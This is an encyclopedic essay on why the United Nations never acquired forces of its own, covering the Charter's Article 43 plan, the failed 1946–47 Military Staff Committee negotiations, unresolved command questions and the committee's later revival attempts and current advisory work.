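# Why the United Nations never acquired standing military forces of its own

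## What the UN Charter provided for instead of a UN army

The United Nations (UN) is an organisation of states, which the Allies of the Second World War founded in 1945 to keep international peace and security. It has never had an army. Its blue-helmeted soldiers belong to the armies of member states, which lend them to one operation at a time. The great powers considered a permanent international force in 1944, before the Cold War began, and rejected it. Under the Charter of the United Nations, the organisation's founding treaty, each state would instead keep its own forces and agree by treaty to send a stated part of them when the UN asked. That plan also failed, for different reasons.

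### The Security Council and the veto

The Security Council has the power to call on member states for forces. It has fifteen members (eleven until 1965). China, France, Russia (which took over the Soviet Union's seat), the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members. The General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, elects the other ten to two-year terms. Under Article 25, all UN members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. On matters of peace and security, the Assembly can only make recommendations.

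A Council decision needs nine votes, and on anything beyond procedure these must include the concurring votes of the five permanent members. Any one of the five can therefore veto a proposal, although in practice the Council does not treat an abstention as a veto. Article 27 requires a state that is party to a dispute to abstain while the Council is trying to settle that dispute peacefully. This duty does not apply once the Council turns to sanctions or force, so a permanent member accused of aggression may veto action against itself.

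The great powers disagreed on this point in 1944, when they met at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington to draft the plan for the new organisation. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet ambassador, held that the great powers must be unanimous even when one of them was a party to the dispute. According to the diary of Edward Stettinius, the Under Secretary of State who led the American delegation, President Roosevelt answered that in America husbands and wives in trouble could state their case but never vote on it. Neither side gave way. On voting, the *Dumbarton Oaks Proposals* (1944) contain only a note that the question is still under consideration. The American Historical Association's *Building a Workable Peace* (1946) places the compromise at Yalta, where Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin met in February 1945.

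At the San Francisco conference that completed the Charter that spring, smaller states tried once more to limit the veto. Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, wrote in *Evatt to Bruce* that a large majority there wanted it to apply only to military and economic sanctions. The smaller states' amendment failed, but it would still have let each permanent member block the use of force, which suggests that the veto over force was never in much danger.

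### From a threat to the use of force

Chapter VII of the Charter, Articles 39 to 51, governs enforcement. Under Article 39 the Security Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then recommend a course of action or decide on measures. Article 41 covers measures short of armed force, such as cutting trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations, and the Council may call on all members to apply them. Under Article 42 the Council may take action by air, sea or land forces if it considers that the Article 41 measures "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate".

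Article 42 allows the Council to use force if it considers that sanctions would be inadequate, so it does not have to wait for them to fail. The Charter's general bar on UN interference in a state's domestic affairs does not prevent enforcement. Article 42 also plainly indicates that the drafters had member states' forces in mind, since the operations it lists are to be carried out by forces "of Members of the United Nations".

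Article 51 also preserves the right of states to act in individual or collective self-defence against an armed attack without a Council decision. The right lasts until the Council has taken the measures necessary to restore peace.

### Who was to supply the forces

Article 43 was meant to provide the forces for using this power. In it, all members undertake to make armed forces, assistance and facilities, including rights of passage across their territory, available to the Council "on its call and in accordance with a special agreement or agreements". Each agreement is to set the numbers and types of forces, their readiness and general location, and the help the state will give. The Council is to open negotiations "as soon as possible", and each signatory state must ratify its agreement under its own constitution.

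The general duty dates from 1945, but what each state must provide depends on a second treaty. Until a state has concluded one, the Council has no agreed battalion or airfield to call on from that state. Scheffer (1995), in *United Nations Peace Operations and Prospects for a Standby Force*, explains that the terms could vary widely. One government might offer troops and another equipment or passage, and several governments might sign a single agreement together.

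Under the 1944 Dumbarton Oaks text, members would have concluded the agreements "among themselves", subject to the Council's approval. At San Francisco, the drafters made the Council itself a party and gave it the job of starting the talks. Levin (2024) argues in *A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter* that the articles probably remain legally in force, and that the Council could begin negotiations by a procedural vote, which cannot be vetoed. Any state could still decline to sign or ratify an agreement.

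Canada proposed Article 44 at San Francisco in response to a complaint from countries that would supply troops but had no seat on the Council. Before calling on such a country for forces, the Council must invite it to join in the decisions about how those forces are used, and this includes a vote, according to the United Nations yearbook for 1946–47. The Dutch delegate called this principle "no military action without representation", but the right is narrower than that. The Council has already decided to use force by the time it sends the invitation, and the invited country votes only on the use of its own contingent. The right also applies only to forces supplied under Article 43, and no country has ever supplied any, so it has never been used. Levin found that in July 2024 none of the seven largest contributors to UN peacekeeping sat on the Council.

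Article 45 requires members to hold national air force contingents "immediately available" for urgent joint action. At San Francisco, the Australian delegates worried that the article mentioned only air forces and asked why land and naval forces should be any slower. The British delegate replied that the wording merely stressed how quickly air power could act, and the Americans added that the special agreements could create other rapid forces too. Australia dropped its objection on condition that the drafting committee record these interpretations in its report.

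Under Articles 46 and 47, the Council makes its military plans with the help of a Military Staff Committee, which consists of the chiefs of staff of the five permanent members or their representatives. The committee was to have the "strategic direction" of any forces at the Council's disposal, but it has never directed a force. At the San Francisco conference, the Philippines, with Mexico's support, wanted the committee to include the chiefs of staff of every member state. The conference refused, arguing that only a small group could make military decisions. The drafters put off the question of who would command the troops in the field, writing that it "shall be worked out subsequently".

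Since these agreements would take time, the drafters added an interim rule, Article 106. Until enough agreements are in force for the Council to begin its work under Article 42, the five great powers are to consult one another, and other members where needed, on joint action on the organisation's behalf. The rule came from the Dumbarton Oaks text, which named only the four signatories of the Moscow declaration of October 1943: the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China. The Charter added France. The rule's obvious weakness was that it relied on the same powers agreeing with one another. The General Assembly later rejected a draft resolution recommending its use. Formally, the interim period has never ended, because no such agreements exist.

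### The choice at Dumbarton Oaks

The planners of 1944 had in mind the failure of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, to stop the aggressions of the 1930s. According to the UN's own history of the period, states generally agreed that the League's fatal weakness had been its lack of armed force. A speaker in the Security Council in 1947, whom Levin quotes, said more precisely that the League had relied "solely upon the individual action of Member States" to carry out its sanctions. The planners concluded that they should obtain states' commitment beforehand.

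*Freedom from Attack*, a wartime survey in Time of schemes for an international police, described a force of national units under international orders as the League's own model. It said the model had failed for reasons other than its mechanics and predicted that it would return after the war. It also said that no national army would ever march without its own government's consent. If that is right, an agreement signed in advance does less than the planners hoped, because a government that no longer wants to fight can still withhold its troops.

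A true international army had little official support by the time the delegates met. In his *Statement to the Press* of 15 June 1944, President Roosevelt said he was not considering "a superstate with its own police forces" and proposed that nations keep adequate forces of their own, available for joint action. A British memorandum also rejected an international police force and asked for a joint military staff modelled on the Anglo-American one, according to *World Security League*, a New York dispatch in the newspaper archive Papers Past. The Soviet plan went furthest, according to *International Air Corps* (1944) in New Zealand's Nelson Evening Mail. Moscow also thought a police force impractical, but suggested an air corps of volunteers from all nations to carry out the instructions of the new organisation's council.

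There were bolder plans outside government. The Spectator (1944) published one for a force under the new authority's direct control, paid for entirely from the authority's general budget, with no state obliged to contribute. Even under this plan, the force could grow only as it proved its worth, and the authority would need to turn to its members in a larger emergency.

The Dumbarton Oaks talks with the Soviet Union ran from 21 August to 28 September 1944, and those with China followed until 7 October, according to the US State Department's Office of the Historian. Stettinius summarised the American proposal for his superior in *Progress Report on Dumbarton Oaks Conversations*. Each state would hold a fixed quota of air, sea and land forces ready to move on the council's order, and a warning order would state when they came under the council's command. The British agreed. The Russians asked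 whether this ruled out an international air corps under the council's direct control. The Americans replied that their formula was more comprehensive because it also covered sea and land forces.

The "international air force" that the Soviet Union proposed would have been less of a separate force than its name implied. Stettinius's *Extracts From the Personal Diary of the Under Secretary of State* records a private talk in which Gromyko told him that the four powers would put aircraft at the council's disposal so that it need not wait many days for a government's authorisation. Stettinius asked whether this meant a new uniform, special insignia and a council officer in command. "Not at all", said Gromyko, who had in mind British, Soviet and American planes flying together under one Allied command. He later told Roosevelt that his government would drop the term "international air force" if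 the Americans seriously objected to it.

Stettinius also faced a constitutional difficulty, because the US Senate had a say in whether a council could use American forces at a moment's notice. Roosevelt thought he could win that argument. The solution in the final text was for a legislature to approve the special agreement once, at ratification, after which the forces would be on call. Article 45, with its national air contingents, looks like what survived of the Soviet proposal. Some allies regretted losing the rest. The Australian Commonwealth Government cabled London that it saw considerable value in an international air force. In *Cranborne to Commonwealth Government* (1944), Lord Cranborne replied that the important feature of the British proposals was the military staff committee, which the conference had now accepted in principle.

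According to Scheffer, the powers examined a permanent force in detail, decided against it and chose an on-call force. The UN therefore lacks both an army of its own, which the founders never promised, and the on-call national forces described in Article 43, which they did promise and which every member accepted a duty to help provide. According to *Article 43*, a chapter of the UN's record of its own practice, no agreements under that article "have been negotiated or signed". The one attempt at a general plan, a 1947 report, failed because the permanent members disagreed.

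### Other kinds of force

Governments have since used or proposed several other arrangements, and their names are easily confused.

The UN has never had a standing force, meaning one that exists permanently under its own authority. The air corps the Soviet Union proposed, as newspapers described it in August 1944, would have come close.

A standby force consists of national units that a government pledges in advance but keeps under its own control until it chooses to release them. The UN's Standby Arrangements System of the 1990s worked this way. By June 1995, Scheffer reports, 44 states had said they would take part, though their offers were conditional. An Article 43 force would also have stayed in barracks at home, but the governments supplying it would have had a treaty obligation to send it.

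In peacekeeping, the UN itself runs operations with national contingents. Originally, these operations required the consent of the parties and used force only in self-defence. The classic case is the force that the General Assembly sent to Egypt during the Suez Crisis of 1956. Peace enforcement is the use of force to make a party comply, as in Libya in 2011, when the Security Council authorised states to protect civilians and enforce a ban on flights.

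An authorized coalition is a group of states that uses force under its own command with the Council's permission, like the one that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. Its operation can also be "peace enforcement", a term that describes what a force is for rather than who commands it. Levin counts three peace-enforcement operations in the UN's history, in Korea, Kuwait and Libya. The Council had no troops of its own to send, so in each case it turned to states that were willing to fight.

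## The failed talks of 1946–1947 on supplying national forces

On 16 February 1946, a month after its first meeting, the Security Council told the Military Staff Committee to begin by studying Article 43 from the military point of view. The committee, which had first met in London two weeks earlier, moved to New York and resumed work on 25 March. It decided to settle the general principles of a UN force first and put off everything else until the Council had approved them.

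The work went slowly. In December 1946 the General Assembly asked the Council to speed it up. According to the Council's records, a delegate said early in 1947 that he knew of no progress before September 1946 and called the progress since then "hardly perceptible". On 13 February 1947 the Council gave the committee until 30 April to submit its principles.

### The report of 30 April 1947

The committee met the deadline with a text of 41 articles, reprinted in full in *The Security Council*, a chapter of the United Nations' 1946–47 yearbook. (Below, "draft article" means one of these 41, and "Article" means one in the Charter.) The five delegations agreed on 25 of the draft articles. The force would consist of units from existing national armies, navies and air forces, chosen from the best trained and equipped. The permanent members would supply most of the force at first, and a smaller state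 could offer facilities or other help instead of troops. Each contributor would equip, transport and reinforce its own contingent. The committee made no recommendation on who would pay for operations.

Sixteen draft articles remained in dispute. The Soviet delegation stood alone against the other four on eleven, so the split appeared to be four against one. Two more articles divided the five delegations three ways, and one or two other delegations sided with the Soviet Union on the remaining three.

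The Council opened its debate on 4 June 1947. According to the UN Security Council's *Official Records, Second Year, No. 43* (1947), the American delegate, Herschel Johnson, began by ruling out a standing force like a nation's, because the UN "is not a world government". He wanted national contingents that would together form "a mobile force able to strike quickly at long range", with bombers, aircraft carriers and landing forces like those that had defeated Japan. Andrei Gromyko, speaking for the Soviet Union two days later, argued that a relatively small force would do, because Germany and Japan were beaten and the Assembly had just called for a general reduction of armaments.

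The Council took the agreed draft articles first, and between 18 and 24 June it adopted nearly all of them, subject to a final decision on the report as a whole. It then turned to the disputed articles and got no further than draft article 11, on what each permanent member should contribute.

### Equal or comparable contributions

The Soviet text of draft article 11 required the permanent members to supply land, sea and air forces "on the principle of equality" in both overall strength and composition. The other four accepted a text that required only a "comparable" overall contribution from each and allowed the mix of land, sea and air forces to differ widely.

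In the UN Security Council's *Official Records, Second Year, No. 44* (1947), Gromyko argued for the Soviet Union that the five powers should make equal contributions because the Charter gave them equal status and equal responsibility for peace. If one power sent mainly aircraft, another mainly ships and a third mainly infantry, he said, some would hold a dominant position in the force and might use it for their own ends. He also saw a military advantage in equal contributions, since each of the five would have a balanced contingent ready on its territory.

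The other four permanent members answered that the five did not have equal forces. France, which favoured equal responsibility and equal sacrifice, called it "Utopian" to expect contributions equal in quantity and quality. China agreed that exact equality was an ideal but would not weaken the force to achieve it. The American delegation objected that equal contributions would reduce every component to match the weakest that any permanent member could provide.

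Suppose, for example, that the five members could spare 10, 5, 1, 0 and 0 aircraft carriers. Because each must give the same number, the UN force would get none, although the members had sixteen to spare. Neither the Soviet Union nor China actually had a carrier in 1947. If the members could spare 1,000, 600, 400, 250 and 50 aircraft, each would give 50, and the force would have 250 of a possible 2,300.

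The Soviet text allowed a permanent member to depart from equality if it asked to and the Council permitted it by special decision. In the example, if the Council excused the two members without carriers, the other three would give one each. If it excused the third as well, the remaining two would give five each, and the force would at last have ten. The Council would have had to repeat this for many types of weapon, and presumably any permanent member could have vetoed an exception. The Americans concluded that such deviations "would of necessity become the rule".

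Gromyko replied that exceptions to equality would be few because the force would be small enough for even the weaker powers to match the stronger ones. His argument depended on the size of the force, which the committee had not yet proposed. On 25 June the Council asked the committee for a provisional estimate of the force.

The committee replied on 30 June with separate national estimates. The table gives the American, British and French figures for troops and aircraft in the whole force; all three estimates also included warships. The last two columns divide these figures by five, to show what each permanent member would have contributed if the five had supplied the whole force in equal shares.

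| Delegation | Army divisions | Aircraft | Divisions from each member, if equal | Aircraft from each member, if equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 3,800 | 4 | 760 |
| United Kingdom | 8 to 12 | 1,200 | 1.6 to 2.4 | 240 |
| France | 16 | 1,275 | 3.2 | 255 |

The Soviet Union gave no figures in that reply. It had accepted the draft article on estimating the force's strength only on condition that the others accepted equality, so it wanted that principle settled before the numbers. The estimates support part of Gromyko's argument. Equal shares of the force in the British estimate would have been far easier to supply than equal shares of the American one, which called for more than three times as many aircraft. The estimates also show that the Western governments were some way from agreeing on what the force was for.

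On 30 June the Council also asked the committee what "initially" meant in the draft articles on the permanent members' contributions, and received an answer on 7 July. The Council adjourned the discussion on 15 July without agreeing on draft article 11, and did not resume it. The subject stayed on the list of matters before the Council, according to the United Nations.

### The disputes the Council never reached

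The Council did not discuss the other fifteen disputed draft articles. Several of them affected governments more directly than the size of contributions did, because they would have decided whose soldiers could be in whose country, and for how long.

The four powers wanted the troops to withdraw "as soon as possible" after an operation, on dates set by the Council. The Soviet Union wanted them home within thirty to ninety days unless the Council decided otherwise. Troops still in a country that had only granted them passage or a place to stay would get up to thirty more days.

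Both texts left the final decision on withdrawal to the Council, but the veto had a different effect under each. Under the four-power text, the Council had to approve the troops' departure, so a single permanent member, possibly the one that had supplied them, could keep them in place by voting no. Under the Soviet text, the Council had to approve any longer stay, so a single permanent member could force the troops to leave. Gromyko himself made the point about the four-power text in the Council. Under the Soviet text, his government would have gained the power to force a withdrawal with its own veto.

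The four answered that nobody could know in advance how long an operation would need, and the American delegation did not want the committee to restrict the Council. Britain also objected to the Soviet rule on where the troops must go, because it wanted them to return to the locations named in the special agreements, which might be abroad.

China, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted every special agreement to contain a general guarantee of passage and of the use of a member's available bases. France accepted the inclusion of bases but wanted each agreement to list them, arguing that the Charter did not oblige states to make all their bases available. The Soviet Union rejected any mention of bases. Gromyko argued that they were neither "assistance" nor "facilities" under Article 43, that they would infringe the host's sovereignty, and that strong states would use them to put pressure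 on weak ones.

The Americans considered bases the most important part of "facilities". Johnson told the Council that the huge forces his country had raised in the war could not have struck the enemy without bases nearby. As a safeguard, the four powers proposed an article under which a state would keep sovereignty, control and command over any base it made available. The Soviet delegation rejected that article too, since accepting it would have conceded that the agreements could cover bases.

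The permanent members disagreed about where contingents should be stationed until the Council called on them. The Soviet Union wanted them kept in their own countries, except for those in occupied ex-enemy states. This exception suited the Soviet Union, which had troops in Germany. China, the United Kingdom and the United States would have let each member keep its contingent anywhere it had a legal right to station troops. France proposed a list of permitted places, including countries that had granted access by a published treaty.

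Johnson thought it a natural advantage that members' forces were already spread around the world, because the Council could then act sooner. Gromyko thought the forces' locations would be used to make foreign garrisons permanent with the UN's approval. Some troops, he said, had entered other countries decades earlier and were still there as "uninvited guests". Governments had already argued over troops abroad in late 1946, when the Soviet Union pressed for information on those that members kept in other countries, while the United States and Britain insisted on counting troops at home as well.

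**Recall for self-defence.** The sides were different on this issue. France and China wanted a state to be free to take back its contingent for self-defence or in a "national emergency", if it resumed its obligations as soon as possible. They counted floods, fires and attempts to overthrow the government by force as emergencies, and the Chinese government was then fighting a civil war.

The Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all opposed the article. They argued that Article 51 already protected self-defence and that nobody could define an emergency. The American delegation warned that a member could break its agreement without consulting the Council. Yet Britain and the United States accepted most of the substance of the exception they refused to write down. Britain expected that a state that had to use its earmarked troops in a real emergency would have no difficulty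 justifying itself. The United States thought that the Council would recognise such cases, including extraordinary conditions inside a state's own borders.

All five permanent members agreed that each state should supply the troops it contributed, but they disagreed about what to do when a state could not. China, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted the Security Council to arrange help from another member. France and the Soviet Union preferred to allow exceptions case by case, each by special decision. Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, feared that a great power that equipped another country's soldiers would come to influence that country's policy.

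Two of the remaining disputes concerned the air contingents of Article 45, which the Soviet Union wanted to leave until the special agreements were in place. Another concerned the appointment of commanders.

### Why the talks failed

One explanation, given by Levin, is that the talks failed because of Cold War pressures and political disagreement among the five permanent members. The voting pattern in the report is consistent with this, as is the timing, since the talks took place in the same months that the wartime alliance broke down. By June 1947 Gromyko was blaming the delay on delegations that had "systematically" put forward proposals contrary to the UN's principles.

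The two sides' positions reflected their different armed forces as well as their distrust of each other. The United States and the United Kingdom had fleets, long-range aircraft and overseas garrisons, and their proposals would have made those assets useful to the Council. The Soviet Union was a land power with no carrier fleet, and its troops abroad were mostly in nearby countries. Its proposals would have kept its rivals' forces at home or sent them back there quickly. Each side could defend its drafts as a reading of the Charter, and each reading suited that side's own forces. Better relations might have produced a compromise on withdrawal dates, but the difference in military capabilities would have remained.

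A second explanation is that none of the five wanted to lose control of its own troops, and that the quarrel with the Soviet Union hid this shared reluctance. The agreed articles and the dispute over emergencies give this view some support. The five readily accepted that no state should be urged to enlarge its forces for the UN's sake, and that contingents would keep their national commanders and discipline. Even the governments that opposed a written right of recall in emergencies assumed that a state in trouble would take its soldiers back.

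France is the main exception. Its delegation argued that the Council could not plan operations if members moved their earmarked forces as they pleased, and proposed requiring the Council's approval for any move likely to affect the forces' availability. The French government was ready to accept this "certain surrender of sovereignty" if the others did too, but they did not. The draft article that four delegations supported required a state only to notify the Council of such a move, and the Soviet Union rejected even that.

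The American record is mixed. Congress had passed a law in 1945 written to fit Article 43 agreements, and Johnson pressed the Council to finish the work in time for the Assembly's session in September. But in a secret memorandum of 9 December, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff (1946), the heads of the armed services, had advised against any commitment to reduce American arms, except on atomic weapons, until the Council had its Article 43 forces, the peace treaties were concluded, and Washington had reassessed the world situation. A slow negotiation therefore did the chiefs little harm, since it also put off any promise to disarm, though this does not show that they wanted the talks to fail.

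Australia held a similar view in public. Its delegate, Colonel Hodgson, told the Council that governments would not disarm until the UN could enforce the Charter. Gromyko argued almost the reverse, that because states were going to disarm, the UN needed only a modest force. Because the two questions were linked, a deadlock on either one held up the other.

The five permanent members also had little to gain from success, as the Belgian delegate, Fernand van Langenhove, pointed out on the first day of the debate. Because of the veto, the force could never act against one of them, and he concluded that the system would not work in precisely the wars that could break world peace. Even without the Cold War, a permanent member would have had little incentive to give up some control over its troops in return for a force that could be used only against smaller states, which it could usually have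 dealt with by other means.

The two explanations are compatible but cover different periods. Rivalry with the Soviet Union best explains why the Council stopped in July 1947, and why it stopped at draft article 11. It does not explain why nobody finished the work later, and shared reluctance is the better explanation for that. In November 1950 the Assembly asked the Council to find ways of applying Article 43 as soon as possible, but the Council never considered the request. When the Cold War ended, the Council could have reopened negotiations but, as Levin notes, relied on ad hoc coalitions instead.

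## The Military Staff Committee and the unsolved question of command

In June 1947, the Security Council provisionally adopted five draft articles on who would command a UN force, and all five permanent members accepted them. The Council's talks broke down soon afterward over what each power should contribute. The articles never took effect because the Council did not adopt the report that contained them, but they are still the closest it has come to settling command for Article 43 forces.

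### Who could give orders to whom

Article 47 of the Charter gives the Military Staff Committee "strategic direction" and leaves the question of command for later. The Charter defines neither term. In ordinary military usage, strategic direction means choosing the aims of a campaign and allotting forces to them, while command is the authority to give units orders and see that they obey.

The agreed draft articles, numbered 36 to 40 in the UN's printed text, covered the transfer from national to UN authority. Contingents would stay under the exclusive command of the states that supplied them until the Council called on them, and would then come under the Council's "control". That word evidently needed care, since a note specified that it be translated as *autorité* in French and by a word meaning subordination in Russian. The Council would decide when and where the committee took up strategic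 direction, and when that direction ended.

Each state would nevertheless keep firm control over its own soldiers. It would appoint the commander of its contingent, and its own military discipline would apply "at all times". The commander could also communicate directly with his own authorities "on all matters", including orders he objected to.

Draft article 41, on a commander for the whole force, remained in dispute, and the Council never discussed it. China, the Soviet Union and the United States wanted the Council to be able to appoint an "over-all commander" on the committee's advice. France and the United Kingdom preferred a "supreme commander", with separate commanders-in-chief for land, sea and air forces under him. The Soviet Union and the United States were on the same side, so the dispute did not follow Cold War lines.

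Neither version listed the commander's powers. The other draft articles show how little the contributing states had left for him.

| Matter | Who would decide |
|---|---|
| Whether to use the force, and for what | Security Council |
| Where to base the troops during an operation | Security Council |
| Strategic direction | Military Staff Committee, under the Council |
| Who commands a contingent | The state that supplied it |
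| Discipline | The state that supplied the contingent |
| Supplies, transport and replacements | The state that supplied the contingent |

The draft articles contained no procedure for a refused order. Suppose the Security Council had sent a French division and a Canadian brigade to retake a port, and the overall commander ordered the Canadians to attack. The Canadian general could have consulted Ottawa before obeying. If Ottawa told him to wait, the overall commander could have protested to the Military Staff Committee, and the committee to the Council, but he could not have dismissed the general or put him on trial. The Council could have reminded Canada of its treaty obligations, but any permanent member could have vetoed the reminder.

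Allied armies have often fought under similar terms, and Levin compares Article 43 troops to forces under a unified allied command. But allies usually share an enemy, while the five chiefs of staff on the committee would have represented rival powers. The Charter gives the committee no voting rule, and in 1947 the committee made recommendations only where all five delegations agreed. A force directed that way could have lost its strategy mid-campaign if one of the five powers withdrew its agreement.

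### The attempts at revival

For four decades the committee had nothing to direct. The *January 2015 Monthly Forecast* (2014), published by the research group Security Council Report, called it a victim of Cold War divisions. The committee kept meeting, however, and an entry in one of the Council's annual reports in the early 1990s recorded 26 meetings, one a fortnight, and added that the committee "remained prepared to carry out the functions assigned to it". According to the United Nations, Australia complained in the General Assembly in 1994 that the entry was the same as the previous year's.

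Interest in the Military Staff Committee had returned by the late 1980s. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet Union began to press for a stronger UN, and in 1987 the General Assembly debated a "comprehensive system of international peace and security", which Moscow and its allies had promoted. One speaker, unnamed in the UN's summary, called for wider use of both the committee and peacekeeping forces.

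After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council used resolution 665 to ask the states whose warships were enforcing the embargo on Iraq to use the committee's mechanisms "as appropriate". This was the only Council resolution between 1985 and 1999 to mention a role for the committee. Resolution 678, which authorised the use of force in November 1990, did not mention one. The United States had opposed efforts to put the allied forces under the committee's command, as Levin notes, and the coalition fought under its own command.

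Boutros Boutros-Ghali, the UN Secretary-General, tried to go further in his report *An Agenda for Peace* (1992). He argued that the old political obstacles to Article 43 agreements should no longer prevail, and recommended that the Security Council open negotiations with the committee's support. He thought that simply having forces on call could deter an aggressor. He wanted to limit the committee's role to enforcement under Chapter VII, and did not want it to plan or run peacekeeping operations.

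Boutros-Ghali expected that Article 43 forces would respond to outright aggression but would not be available for some time. He proposed separate "peace enforcement units" for a more common problem, ceasefires that the parties had signed and then broken. Member states would supply these units from volunteers, train them extensively within their national forces and keep them on call. The units would carry heavier weapons than peacekeepers, and the Council would send them in clearly defined circumstances, with terms of reference fixed in advance. He based the proposal on Article 40, which lets the Council call for provisional measures to stop a situation from getting worse.

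The General Assembly's Special Committee on Peacekeeping Operations endorsed the call for Article 43 talks, but several of its members doubted that the enforcement units would work. They expected that the units would have to take sides, compromising the neutrality of any peacekeepers already there. They also doubted that governments would keep troops on call, or that the Secretary-General and his staff could command such units in the field. The plan was weak on this last point, because Boutros-Ghali had reserved the Military Staff Committee for Article 43 forces and left the units most likely to fight under a civilian office with little experience of directing combat.

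Russia was the permanent member keenest to use Article 43 and the committee. In 1992 it proposed using both, along with regional sub-committees, against states that broke the peace or defied the Council. It later suggested adding the main suppliers of troops to the committee, which could then "assume general command of operations" under the Council. Levin cites a contemporary view that Russia hoped to restrain American power. Cyprus, Italy, Singapore, Sudan and Tanzania also spoke in favour of Article 43.

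The United States and the United Kingdom were hesitant and never publicly supported the idea. Both could already lead coalitions under their own officers, so they had little reason to let Russian and Chinese generals help direct their forces. In 1997 the Council dropped Article 43 agreements from the list of matters before it, fifty years after it had last discussed them.

The revival brought troop contributors a smaller gain, the Council's 1996 promise to meet with them regularly. Tunisia argued that regular consultation with contributors would merely put into practice Article 47, which lets the committee invite other states to take part in its work. The Czech Republic even invoked Article 44 when it asked to join a Council discussion on Liberia, where Czech personnel were serving, although the article strictly covers only forces supplied under Article 43.

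In 2004 a panel of experts appointed by Kofi Annan, Boutros-Ghali's successor, proposed abolishing the committee. Member states rejected this, and at the September 2005 World Summit they instead asked the Council to consider the committee's composition, mandate and working methods.

### What the committee does now

The chiefs of staff delegate the work to the military advisers at their countries' missions in New York, who take monthly turns in the chair, according to the United Nations' *Committee Format*. The rules still require a meeting every fourteen days. In 2023 the committee met 33 times and discussed 39 topics, mostly about current UN operations, as Just Security's *The United Nations in Hindsight* reports.

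The committee came closest to its Charter role in February 2012, when the five permanent members asked it to assess an African Union plan to enlarge its force in Somalia from 12,000 to 17,731 troops and send it beyond Mogadishu. In a paper adopted on 17 February, the committee judged the plan feasible but warned that a counterinsurgency phase might follow and put the intended outcome at risk (Sievers and Daws 2015, *Assessments prepared by the MSC on specific peacekeeping operations*). Five days later the Council approved the increase in resolution 2036, which dealt with several of the same points. The committee's influence on the result is hard to measure because it had endorsed a plan that others wrote.

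In 2014 the Military Staff Committee wrote a paper on the UN operation in the Central African Republic, though the Council had not requested one. The paper criticised the UN's planning as inflexible and unresponsive, and blamed the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, for recommending over-ambitious mandates. Levin finds no sign that the paper had much effect.

The committee also began to visit operations. In Côte d'Ivoire in 2015 it found that UN headquarters expected most trouble in the west during the coming election, while the commanders there were more worried about Abidjan, the largest city. It sided with the commanders. *Military Staff Committee missions to the field* (Sievers and Daws, 2015) explains that each visit needs the consent of all five permanent members, and that the committee does not normally report to the Council directly. Its members take any agreed view to their own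 ambassadors.

The need for consent has since become a practical obstacle. Host countries' visa rules complicated Russia's participation, and this and the pandemic stopped the committee's visits between 2018 and 2021. The visits resumed without Russia, which has withheld its support for the resulting reports, so the committee has formally released no reports since 2018.

The Committee has been more successful in opening up to the Council's ten elected members. From 2010 they attended by invitation, but only for the middle of each meeting. The five permanent members consulted first, called the others in, and sent them out again before concluding. Since February 2024 the elected members have had a standing invitation to attend throughout. They still need that invitation, because only an amendment to the Charter could make them full members.

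The committee has also produced more written work. The United Nations' *Report of the Military Staff Committee* (2019) took up three pages of the Council's annual report for 2018, and since 2022 the committee has sent the Council a separate report every year. In February 2024 it wrote to the Council's president to urge contingency planning across all eleven UN peacekeeping operations, in case any had to withdraw quickly. The United Nations' *Letter dated 17 December 2024* (2024) covers that year's activities in 24 pages, mostly lists of meetings, representatives and correspondence. According to the United Nations' *Letter dated 11 February 2025* (2025), the members agreed to assess the UN force in South Sudan in April 2025.

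All this work is advisory. The Secretariat manages peacekeeping operations, and states that fight with the Council's permission keep command of their own troops. Secretary-General António Guterres did not propose changing this when he presented a review of UN peace operations to the General Assembly on 26 August 2026. In his opening remarks, according to the UN transcript *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing by the Secretary-General*, he said that regional organisations or coalitions might sometimes be justified in leading enforcement, but he did not mention Article 43 or the committee.

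### Whether Articles 43 to 47 are still law

Levin thinks these articles probably remain in force, although states have used almost none of them in eight decades and one could reasonably argue that they have lapsed. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) lets the parties terminate a provision if all of them consent, but UN members have not even consulted one another about doing so. The Convention also allows termination after a serious breach by a party. Article 43, however, puts the duty to start negotiations on the Council, which is not a party to the Charter. A critic could answer that the states on the Council are responsible for its inaction. Even then, the other parties would have to agree unanimously to end the provision, and they have not.

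The Convention's remaining grounds for ending a treaty fit no better. Impossibility of performance counts only if it is permanent, and the cooperation of the early 1990s showed that great-power divisions can pass. A fundamental change of circumstances counts only if the parties did not foresee it, and the drafters of 1945 knew that the great powers might fall out.

Under the older doctrine of desuetude, a rule may lapse through long disuse. Lawyers disagree about whether the doctrine survives alongside the Convention. Where it applies, a disused rule lapses only if the parties' conduct shows that they have agreed to drop it, or if states have come to follow a contrary custom because they believe the law requires it. The Council's habit of authorising coalitions is the best evidence for such an agreement. Levin replies that standby forces and coalitions can exist side by side, as they have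 in the African Union, which created a standby force on the Charter's model and kept using coalitions. States have also not justified their failure to use Article 43 by claiming that it has lapsed.

This reasoning is persuasive, but it depends partly on Levin's reading of "as soon as possible" as giving the Council latitude. If the Council can wait eighty years without breaking its duty to negotiate, that duty barely constrains it.

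Levin suggests that the Council could open talks by changing its working methods or its rules of procedure, which takes only a procedural vote. He calls this route "veto-proof" but concedes in a footnote that a permanent member could dispute whether the proposal was procedural. That preliminary question is subject to the veto, so the member could first block the procedural label and then veto the proposal. Even if talks began, a decision to deploy the forces would almost certainly be open to the veto.

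### The case for revival and the case against

The stronger case is for using the committee as an adviser. The Council sends soldiers into danger largely on the Secretariat's advice, and a working committee would give the Council a second opinion from military professionals. The Somalia and Côte d'Ivoire episodes show that the five powers' officers can agree on specific advice about an operation.

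The case for Article 43 agreements is that they would spare the Council from negotiating for troops for each operation and might deter some aggressors. They would also put Article 44 into effect, which Levin describes as the only way to give more states a vote in the Council without amending the Charter. States with a say in an operation might be more willing to supply troops for it.

The Charter's text is unclear about how many votes are needed when countries contributing troops join the Council to decide on deploying them. If twelve contributors joined the fifteen Council members and the threshold stayed at nine, a decision could pass by nine votes to eighteen, provided no permanent member voted against it. Levin thinks the Charter might require a higher threshold in such cases.

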